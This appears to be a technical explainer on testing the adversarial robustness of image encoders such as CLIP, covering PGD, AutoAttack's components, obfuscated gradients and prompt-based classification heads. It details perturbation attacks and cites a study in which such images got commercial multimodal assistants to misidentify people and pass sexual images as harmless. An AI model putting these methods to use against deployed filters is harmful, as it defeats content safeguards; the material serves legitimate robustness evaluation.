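# Testing the adversarial robustness of embedding models that have no classification layer

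## Embedding models and adversarial examples

An embedding model, or *encoder*, is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an *embedding*. An embedding usually has several hundred entries, which may not mean anything individually. The information is in the embedding's position relative to others. Training places inputs with similar content close together, so two photographs of dogs end up nearer to each other than a dog and a truck. A separate component, the *head*, uses the embedding to assign a class or make another decision, and engineers can attach very different heads to the same encoder.

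### CLIP and what people build on it

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released on 5 January 2021. CLIP pairs an image encoder φ with a text encoder ψ. Both output vectors of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The yardstick is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling either vector doesn't change it.

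Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. In the resulting N × N grid, N entries belong to true pairs and the other billion or so to mismatches. The procedure multiplies the grid by a learned scale factor, then treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts came with this image?) and each column as the reverse question. The loss measures how wrong the answers are, averaged over both sets of questions. Lowering it moves true pairs closer together and mismatches further apart, which is why the method is called "contrastive". The pairings are the only correct answers, so training uses no list of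 object classes.

The simplest head for such an encoder is a linear layer trained on labelled embeddings to output class scores. CLIP can also classify images without that training, which makes it a *zero-shot classifier*. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gives the example of sorting dogs from cats by checking whether an image better fits "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". A search engine can store the embeddings of a million pictures and return those nearest to the embedding of a query. A content filter can block whatever lies too close to known bad material. A language model can take the embedding as input and write about the picture. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied two such vision-language models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both use the original CLIP image encoder "frozen", meaning that their developers trained the connection to the language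 model but left the encoder's weights unchanged, so any weakness of the encoder carries over to the larger system.

### Threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine learning system produce a wrong result. Whether a system resists such inputs depends on what the attacker may do, so an evaluation must first specify a *threat model*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any mistake (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

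For images, the usual limit on an attacker's capabilities is a bound ε on the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 116 to 124, and the attacker may change every value in the image this way. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit closely resembles a real attacker. They argue for using these limits anyway because they are precise, and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under realistic attacks.

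A *white-box* attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of any defense. A *black-box* attacker lacks these and can at most send queries and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the old principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Encoders are often public anyway, and anyone can download CLIP. Public encoders can also be used to attack closed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with an old, standard attack algorithm, using only public CLIP models. They then showed the images to commercial systems whose weights they had never seen, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or pass sexual images as harmless, success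 rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

### Projected gradient descent

That algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the allowed range and repeats one update:

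xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

With ε = 4/255 and α = 2/255, each update moves a pixel value by 2 levels, and the projection keeps it within 4 levels of its clean value. Suppose one value was 120 in the clean image and is 123 after a few steps. Its gradient is +0.003, so the update raises it to 125 and the projection brings it back to 124. Another value started at 60 and is now 59, with a gradient of −0.9. The update lowers it to 57, which is within bounds. The second gradient is 300 times as large as the first, but both updates were 2 levels. Equal updates are right under ℓ∞ because each pixel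 has its own limit, and changing one pixel less doesn't allow another to change more. The ℓ2 version scales the gradient to a fixed length and uses that as the step, so more sensitive pixels move further.

*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (Fort, 12 January 2021), published a week after CLIP's release, reported that gradient steps on the image easily fooled the model, typically in fewer than 100 steps. After an attack made CLIP label an image "dog", CLIP labelled the same image "hound" when Fort changed the choices to "kitty", "hound" and "automobile". This suggests that the attack had moved the embedding towards dogs in general and had not just exploited one wording.

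The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports that ten PGD steps at ε = 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold, reduce CLIP's accuracy on a collection of pet photographs from 87.4% to 1.0%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger ε of 8/255 on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. One version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, kept 10.2% accuracy under a single-step white-box attack and 0% under an iterated one. It kept about 41% under black-box attacks, which had to estimate gradients from the model's outputs, so testing with those attacks alone would have made the model look far more robust. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same architecture kept only 2.1% under the iterated attack, so the weakness is not specific to CLIP.

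### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The usual summary of such a test is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the system still handles correctly after the strongest attack tried. If an attack breaks 600 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is 40%, but the other 400 may well have harmful versions within the bound that the attack didn't find. Checking every possible version is infeasible, because at ε = 4/255 each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image can take up to nine levels. Adding a better attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it, so the measurement is an upper bound on the true value.

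The gap between the two can be very large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them owed their good results to *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the gradients were missing, random or useless, so PGD failed to find adversarial images that existed. Some defenses included an operation with no usable derivative, others added randomness, and others ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Attacks that worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, in which Mądry and colleagues trained the network on PGD examples, held up. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, at a bound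 of about 8/255.

According to the same study, it is a warning sign if a single-step attack beats an iterated one or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because the iterated and white-box attackers can do everything their weaker counterparts can. Either result probably means that the gradients are misleading. Wang and colleagues' results for undefended CLIP show neither sign, so its gradients are at least usable, and its accuracy under attack is already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

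The natural remedy is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of the defense under test. Researchers widely adopted adaptive attacks, but this did not suffice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen published defenses, almost all of which their inventors had evaluated with adaptive attacks. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering what would break their own, or had maximised a loss whose highest point did not correspond to an actual error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a fixed test suite such as AutoAttack, the standard one for image classifiers, can refute a claim of robustness but cannot establish one alone.

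### When is an embedding wrong?

All of this assumes that an evaluator can recognise an error. For a classifier, the image z is a successful attack on x if it lies within ε of x and the class with the highest score is not the label y. With an encoder alone there is no label and there are no class scores, and nothing in the vector φ(z) itself shows that it is wrong. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) point out in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* that it is not clear when an altered input has an embedding "too far" from the clean one. The missing label is also a problem for PGD, because the loss in its update rule depends on it. An attacker can instead maximise the distance between φ(z) and φ(x), but somebody still has to decide how much distance is harmful.

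A toy encoder shows why that question has no general answer. Suppose its embeddings have three entries, and it maps an indoor photograph of a dog to (0.80, 0.60, 0). Three programs use this embedding:

- A pet sorter compares it with the embeddings of "a photo of a dog", (1, 0, 0), and "a photo of a cat", (0, 1, 0), and picks the more similar.
- A copy filter is there to stop people from uploading this very photograph again. It blocks any image whose similarity to the stored embedding is at least 0.90.
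- An image search answers the query "a dog on a beach", with embedding (0.80, 0, 0.60), by listing the most similar pictures first. A genuine beach photograph in the collection scores 0.95.

Now let two attackers alter the photograph, each within the permitted ε.

| | Clean photograph | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.71, 0) |
| Similarity to the clean embedding | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
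| Pet sorter: dog / cat | 0.80 / 0.60, "dog" | 0.80 / 0, "dog" | 0.70 / 0.71, "cat" |
| Copy filter | blocks | lets through | blocks |
| Score in the beach search | 0.64 | 1.00, first result | 0.56 |

Attack A moves the embedding a long way but helps the pet sorter, increasing the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 0.20 to 0.80. The same movement gets the photograph past the copy filter and puts an indoor picture at the top of a search for beaches. Attack B hardly moves the embedding and doesn't affect the filter or the search, but it makes the pet sorter give the wrong answer. Any distance threshold low enough to count B as a success would also count A, even though A doesn't harm the pet sorter.

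Real heads also differ in this way. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that rescaling an image embedding doesn't change its cosine similarities, so a zero-shot classifier would give the same answers. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embedding without normalizing its length, so changing that length can badly degrade their output. Schlarmann and colleagues were discussing how to retrain an encoder rather than attacks, but the asymmetry between the heads is the same.

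An attacker can succeed without knowing the classification head. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used only the encoder to alter photographs of cats until their embeddings resembled those of particular dogs, and a classifier on top of that encoder then labeled the cats as dogs. The change in the embeddings counted as an error only because the classifier gave the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a related complaint about research on language models, where it is unclear what counts as a successful attack because there is no single well-defined task. The problem is somewhat smaller for encoders, because the limits on the attacker carry over unchanged from image classification and only the definition of failure is missing. An evaluator can define failure by choosing a head, and the result then holds for that head. The evaluator can also measure how far embeddings move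 without choosing a head, but that does not yet show whether the attack causes errors.

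## What AutoAttack needs from a classifier

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks on image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers often tuned their own attacks poorly and so overestimated the robustness of their defenses. The user supplies a model, labelled images and a bound ε, and the attacks run with fixed settings. They cannot run on a bare encoder, which has neither labels nor class scores. But some parts of the package depend on the classifier much less than others, and the search procedure doesn't depend on it at all.

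### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks use the same search procedure, Auto-PGD (APGD), and differ only in their loss. APGD addresses some weaknesses of standard PGD, which uses a fixed step size even though the result depends heavily on that choice. Standard PGD also doesn't adjust its steps to the total number of iterations, whether 25 or 1,000, or change them when the loss stops rising.

APGD starts with a very large step, α = 2ε. In the ℓ∞ version this is the full width of the allowed range, so one step can carry a pixel value from one edge to the other. After the first step, each iteration computes an ordinary PGD update u and then blends it with the previous movement:

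u = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (u − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The second line adds *momentum*, which keeps the search from reversing completely whenever the gradient changes sign. For example, with ε = 4/255, suppose the first step raised a pixel value from 120 to 124. If the gradient is now negative, the ordinary update would lower the value by 8 levels to 116. APGD takes three quarters of that drop (6 levels) and adds a quarter of the earlier 4-level rise (1 level), so the new value is 119.

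APGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations, the number AutoAttack uses, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval gives the search time to explore with large steps, and the later, shorter ones let it settle quickly. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. There are 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41, so at least 15 of them must have raised it.
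- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since. This catches a search that is going in circles, where most steps may raise the loss without ever reaching a new maximum.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, giving every attack the same budget. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε, which is large enough to make the attack a kind of informed random search.

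APGD depends on a classifier only through its loss. It needs a number to maximize, the gradient of that number with respect to the image, and a region to stay inside. The number could be the distance between the clean and altered embeddings, or another label-free objective.

### Cross-entropy and vanishing gradients

AutoAttack's first attack is a single run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Call the score of class i sᵢ. These raw scores, or *logits*, become probabilities when one exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The loss for an image with correct label y, and its gradient with respect to the image, are:

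CE = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇s_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇sᵢ

Every term of the gradient has a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The factors are then −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any image, so its robustness stays the same. But the probability of the second class becomes exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The single-precision numbers that neural networks normally use cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds all three factors to zero.

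The ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still work. But when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and the step leaves the image unchanged.

To demonstrate this, Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD on each version with 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely reduced accuracy. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. APGD has the same problem, because a better step size can't help when the gradient gives no direction to step in. On the undivided model, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%.

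A model can therefore look robust only because its scores are large. This matters for encoders too, because CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned scale factor before comparing them. Cross-entropy is still useful in the package for attacking randomized models, because maximizing it pushes the probability of the correct class as low as possible. An image that only just crosses into a wrong class may be classified correctly on the next run.

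### Losses that ignore scale

A simpler loss is the margin with its sign reversed, −s_y + maxᵢ≠y sᵢ, usually called the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it, but multiplying them does, so an extreme scale could in principle still mask the gradient. Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference between scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and so on for the scores in descending order:

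DLR = −( s_y − maxᵢ≠y sᵢ ) / ( s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎ )

For logits 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 and adding 7 gives 57, 37 and 17, and DLR is still −20/40 = −0.5. The added 7 cancels in both differences, and the factor of 10 cancels in the ratio.

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest score. If it used the second-highest instead, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the classifier is right, because s_y would be the highest score and the highest wrong score would be the second-highest overall. The loss would then be stuck at −1 with no gradient. The toy pet sorter from the previous section chooses between only "dog" and "cat", so it has no third score and DLR is undefined for it.

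AutoAttack's second attack is APGD on a targeted version of this loss, which steers the image towards one particular wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( s_y − s_t ) / ( s₍₁₎ − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2 )

This needs a fourth class. If the denominator were still s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎ and the target were the third-ranked class, the fraction would again be constant. AutoAttack runs the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, so its default setup assumes ten classes. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the predicted class isn't the target.

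The targeted version, which tries nine target classes, gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Presumably the untargeted attack often moves toward the highest-scoring wrong class when another would be easier to reach. Targeted DLR was also the most dependable attack in AutoAttack. Across all the deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

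DLR discards most of the logits. According to *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023), this weakens gradient attacks on models whose robustness is overestimated mainly because of floating-point errors. The paper proposes an alternative loss, MIFPE, designed to reduce the rounding error.

### FAB and the nearest decision boundary

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the fact that a linear classifier has flat decision boundaries, and the distance to a flat boundary has a simple formula. FAB treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class i:

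distanceᵢ ≈ |sᵢ − s_y| / ‖∇sᵢ − ∇s_y‖

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and class A scores 2 points below the correct class, with a sum of 100. The estimated distance to A's boundary is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255. Class B scores 3 points below the correct class, but its sum is 200, so the estimated distance to its boundary is 0.015, or just under 4/255. FAB therefore moves toward B's boundary, even though A has the higher score.

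It then finds the points on that estimated boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two points with a slight overshoot. Including the original keeps the search from drifting unnecessarily far from it. When an image crosses into a wrong class, FAB records it, moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and repeats the procedure from there. A short final search along the line between the original and the best image found reduces the distance further. FAB outputs a distance for each photograph, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each ε.

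Logit scale cancels in the distance formula, and Croce and Hein prove that FAB's output doesn't change when the logits are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. In their test on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a better step size reduced it further to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% on the original network with no adjustment.

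The basic version of FAB needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that handles one wrong class at a time, again for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The computation per target doesn't grow with the number of classes.

FAB depends on the classifier more than any other part of AutoAttack. APGD can maximize any differentiable loss, but FAB needs a decision boundary between correct and incorrect outputs. An embedding space has no such boundary until the evaluator defines one, for example with a similarity threshold.

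### Square Attack

The fourth attack uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an ℓ∞ version that first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the pixel values in each stripe by the full ε in every color channel. It then picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each color channel, and sets the pixels inside to the corresponding edge of their allowed range. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the margin of the correct class; otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square.

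The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings and a 224 by 224 pixel image, they shrink from 200 pixels wide to 25. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries, each of which runs the model once.

Square Attack needs the correct label and the class scores to compute a margin, but it only checks whether that margin fell after each change to the input. It would work just as well with a cosine similarity or any other number that the attacker can recompute after each change. A system that reveals only its final decision doesn't give the attack enough information.

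One defense in the 2020 tests shows why AutoAttack needs a gradient-free attack. The network was discontinuous, so its gradients poorly predicted how a step would change its output. FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The defense's paper had reported 52.4%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

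### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using even the strongest attack alone would overestimate robustness, because different attacks break different images. For one CIFAR-10 model, 29.73% of images survived targeted DLR and 29.10% survived FAB, but only 26.93% survived all four attacks. The paper that introduced the model had reported 66.9%.

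Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and nine randomized ones, from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. One model for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

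Randomized models required changes to the attacks. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and judged each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 runs. They left FAB out because its images lie almost on the boundary, where a small random variation can undo the error. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine models, by more than 10 points for seven of them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that when AutoAttack detects a randomized defense, it only prints an easily overlooked warning recommending the randomized version, and that this version contains only gradient attacks, which masked gradients can defeat.

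### What came after AutoAttack

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the tests need or to measure robustness more fully than a single ε allows. For example, *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, by Pan, Wu and colleagues, proposes an attack that needs less computation than AutoAttack.

Much of AutoAttack's computation may be unnecessary. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding its components one by one. On one adversarially trained model, APGD with cross-entropy broke 28.6% of images, and adding APGD with targeted DLR raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack broke no more images but increased the average number of model passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. The pattern was nearly the same on two other adversarially trained models. On a fourth model, whose defense relied on obfuscated gradients,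 the two APGD attacks broke 75.6%, FAB again added nothing, and Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%. An evaluator can therefore save a lot of computation by leaving out Square Attack, but only if the gradients are already known to be sound, and checking that is a large part of the test's purpose.

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues propose an alternative to AutoAttack. They object to measuring robustness at a single ε because a model that leads at that value can fall behind at a slightly larger one. When they recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at different ℓ2 bounds, 17 defenses moved by at least five places. They build their ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest change that causes an error and so measure robust accuracy over the whole range of ε. One of these attacks is a new version of APGD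 that reduces the maximum perturbation size after each success and increases it after each failure.

To decide which attacks to include, Scionis and colleagues ran a large pool of them on 17 models and recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An algorithm then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack, or the extra queries for an attack, that most reduced the gap to those records per query. They produced versions that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so users can choose a query limit.

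On 13 models not used in the selection, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the full curve for 10 models under ℓ∞ and 12 under ℓ2. At the standard ℓ∞ bound alone, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it cannot properly test defenses that obfuscate gradients, and Square Attack remains important for such models. These ensembles also do not make encoders easier to test, because a minimum-norm attack shrinks its changes until the error disappears and so cannot start without a definition of error.

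RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, still uses AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum that every new defense should pass, and it should still be treated as one. It is not hard to build a weak defense that passes. If Square Attack makes little progress on a model in 5,000 queries, putting a rounding operation with no usable gradient in front of the model makes both APGD attacks and FAB fail as well. An attacker who knows about the rounding can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and the model is then as vulnerable as before.

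### What an encoder has to borrow

The table lists what each component takes from the model. "Classes" is the smallest number of classes for which the formula works, and the two targeted attacks use ten by default. A set of text prompts can supply most of what an embedding model lacks, because the similarity between an image and each prompt can serve as a class score.

| Component | Correct label | Class scores | Classes | Decision boundary | Gradients | Possible replacement for an encoder |
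|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, search only | no | no | none | no | yes | None needed; it accepts any differentiable objective |
| Cross-entropy | yes | yes | 2 | no | yes | Similarities to text prompts as scores, or distance from the clean embedding |
| DLR | yes | yes | 3 | no | yes | Similarities to three or more prompts; with two, the plain margin |
| Targeted DLR | yes | yes | 4 | no | yes | Similarities to four or more prompts, or similarity to a chosen target embedding |
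| FAB | yes | yes | 2 | yes | yes | A boundary between two prompts, or a similarity threshold |
| Square Attack | yes | yes | 2 | no | no | Any score that one can recompute after each change |

All four attacks also count an altered image as a success if its highest score belongs to a wrong class. Replacing the loss doesn't replace this check. If an evaluator runs APGD on embedding distance and keeps the image whose embedding moved furthest, the result for the toy encoder could be attack A, which doesn't harm the pet sorter.

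## Text prompts as a substitute classification layer

Researchers usually run AutoAttack on an embedding model by first turning the model into a zero-shot classifier. The embeddings of the class prompts don't change during the attack, so they can serve as the weights of a last layer.

### From prompts to logits

For K classes with prompts t₁ to t_K, Schlarmann and colleagues define the score of class k as

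c_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)) = w_k · u(x)

Here u(x) is the image embedding and w_k is the prompt embedding, each divided by its length. If the vectors w_k are the rows of a matrix W, then W u(x) gives all the scores. An ordinary classifier computes its logits in much the same way, except that it learns its matrix during training. For the toy pet sorter, W has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the embedding (0.80, 0.60, 0) scores 0.80 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat".

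Using a single prompt per class is somewhat arbitrary because the wording affects the embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore insert each class name into a fixed set of templates, encode the resulting prompts and average the embeddings for each class. For example, if one prompt for "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and another has (0.60, 0.80, 0), their average is (0.80, 0.40, 0). This average has a length of only 0.89 because the two vectors point in different directions. Dividing by that length gives (0.89, 0.45, 0). Without this last step, a class would score lower merely because its prompt embeddings are more spread out.

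The whole procedure is then:

1. Choose a labelled dataset and take its class names as the class list.
2. Insert the names into the templates, encode the prompts, average them for each class and store the result as W.
3. Combine the image preprocessing, the encoder φ and the matrix W into one function that takes raw pixel values and returns K scores.
4. Measure clean accuracy. Images that the model already gets wrong count as failures.
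5. Run the attacks on the remaining images, with gradients passing through the whole function.
6. Count the images whose correct class still has the highest score after every attack.

The third step is easy to get wrong. CLIP's preprocessing resizes the image, subtracts an average color and divides by about 0.27. If an evaluator applied a bound of 4/255 after that division, the attacker could change the original pixel values by only about 1/255, and the model would look far more robust than it is. *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), the published code for a test-time defense, avoids this by adding the attacker's change before both resizing and division.

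The choice of cosine similarity also affects what the attack looks for. The gradient of class k's score with respect to the image embedding is

(w_k − c_k u) / ‖φ(x)‖

This vector is always at right angles to u, so the attack tries to rotate the embedding and gains nothing by changing its length. That is fine for testing a zero-shot classifier, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embedding at its original length. An attack through prompts therefore doesn't search for all the changes that could harm them.

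### Linear probes and nearest-neighbour heads

An evaluator with labelled images can also get class scores without prompts, by training a linear layer, known as a *linear probe*, on the image embeddings. The probe's scores are Wφ(x) + b, where W and b are learned, and AutoAttack runs on it without changes. A probe can separate classes that are hard to describe in words, but its robustness depends on the labelled data and the training as well as on the encoder. Two probes with the same clean accuracy may rely on different entries of the embedding, some of which may be easier for an attacker to change. A probe also normally uses the embedding without rescaling it, so an attacker can target the embedding's length too. Schlarmann and colleagues mention earlier work that produced robust classifiers by adding linear heads to an encoder adversarially trained without labels.

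A nearest-neighbour head needs no training. It stores the embeddings of labelled images and gives a new image the label of the most similar one. Each class can be scored by the highest similarity to any of its stored images. This score has a usable gradient almost everywhere, although the gradient follows only one stored image at a time. Many such heads instead take a vote among the labels of the five or ten nearest images. If three neighbours are labelled "dog" and two "cat", a tiny change to the embedding normally leaves the count at three to two, so the gradient is zero. This obfuscated gradient would make APGD fail for a reason unrelated to the encoder. The evaluator can attack a smooth version of the vote, which counts every stored image and gives more weight to more similar ones, and then check the altered images against the real vote.

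A prompt head amounts to a nearest-neighbour head that stores one text-derived vector per class. It is popular mainly because it needs no labelled training images and anyone with the same prompts gets the same W.

### The logit scale

When CLIP classifies an image, it multiplies the cosines by a scale factor λ before converting them to probabilities. *ATAC* (2025) gives the usual temperature as 0.01, which means λ = 100. The factor doesn't affect which class wins, so it is tempting to leave it out. For an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss, however, it can matter a great deal. With logits λc_k, the gradient of the loss is

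∇CE = λ ( Σᵢ pᵢ ∇cᵢ − ∇c_y )

The last term pushes the image away from the correct class y. The sum pulls it towards every class in proportion to that class's probability.

Cosines between images and texts usually fall in a narrow band. *CLIPure* (2025) compared the embedding of an image of pure noise with the embeddings of many words, and most of the similarities were around 0.15. If a photograph's cosines with 1,000 class prompts range from 0.1 to 0.3 and λ = 1, the largest probability is only e^0.2, or 1.22, times the smallest. All 1,000 probabilities are then close to 0.001, and the weighted sum of the 1,000 gradients is nearly their plain average. The attack therefore moves the image away from the correct class and towards the average of all the classes, even if one wrong class is much easier to reach.

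With λ = 100, a rival class whose cosine is 0.1 below that of the correct class has a logit 10 lower, so its probability is e^−10, or about 0.000045, times that of the correct class. Rivals further behind have even smaller probabilities, so nearly all the pull comes from the closest ones. For example, suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.30, one rival has 0.28 and the other 998 have 0.15. The close rival then supplies 99.8% of the pull at λ = 100 and about 0.1% at λ = 1.

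The ℓ∞ attack depends on the sign of each gradient entry, not on the gradient's overall size. For example, a small increase in one pixel might raise the correct class's cosine by 1 unit, the close rival's by 3 units and the average class's by 0. At λ = 100 the gradient is proportional to roughly 3 − 1, so the attack raises the pixel value. At λ = 1 it is proportional to roughly 0 − 1, so the attack lowers the pixel value, which moves the image further from the rival's class.

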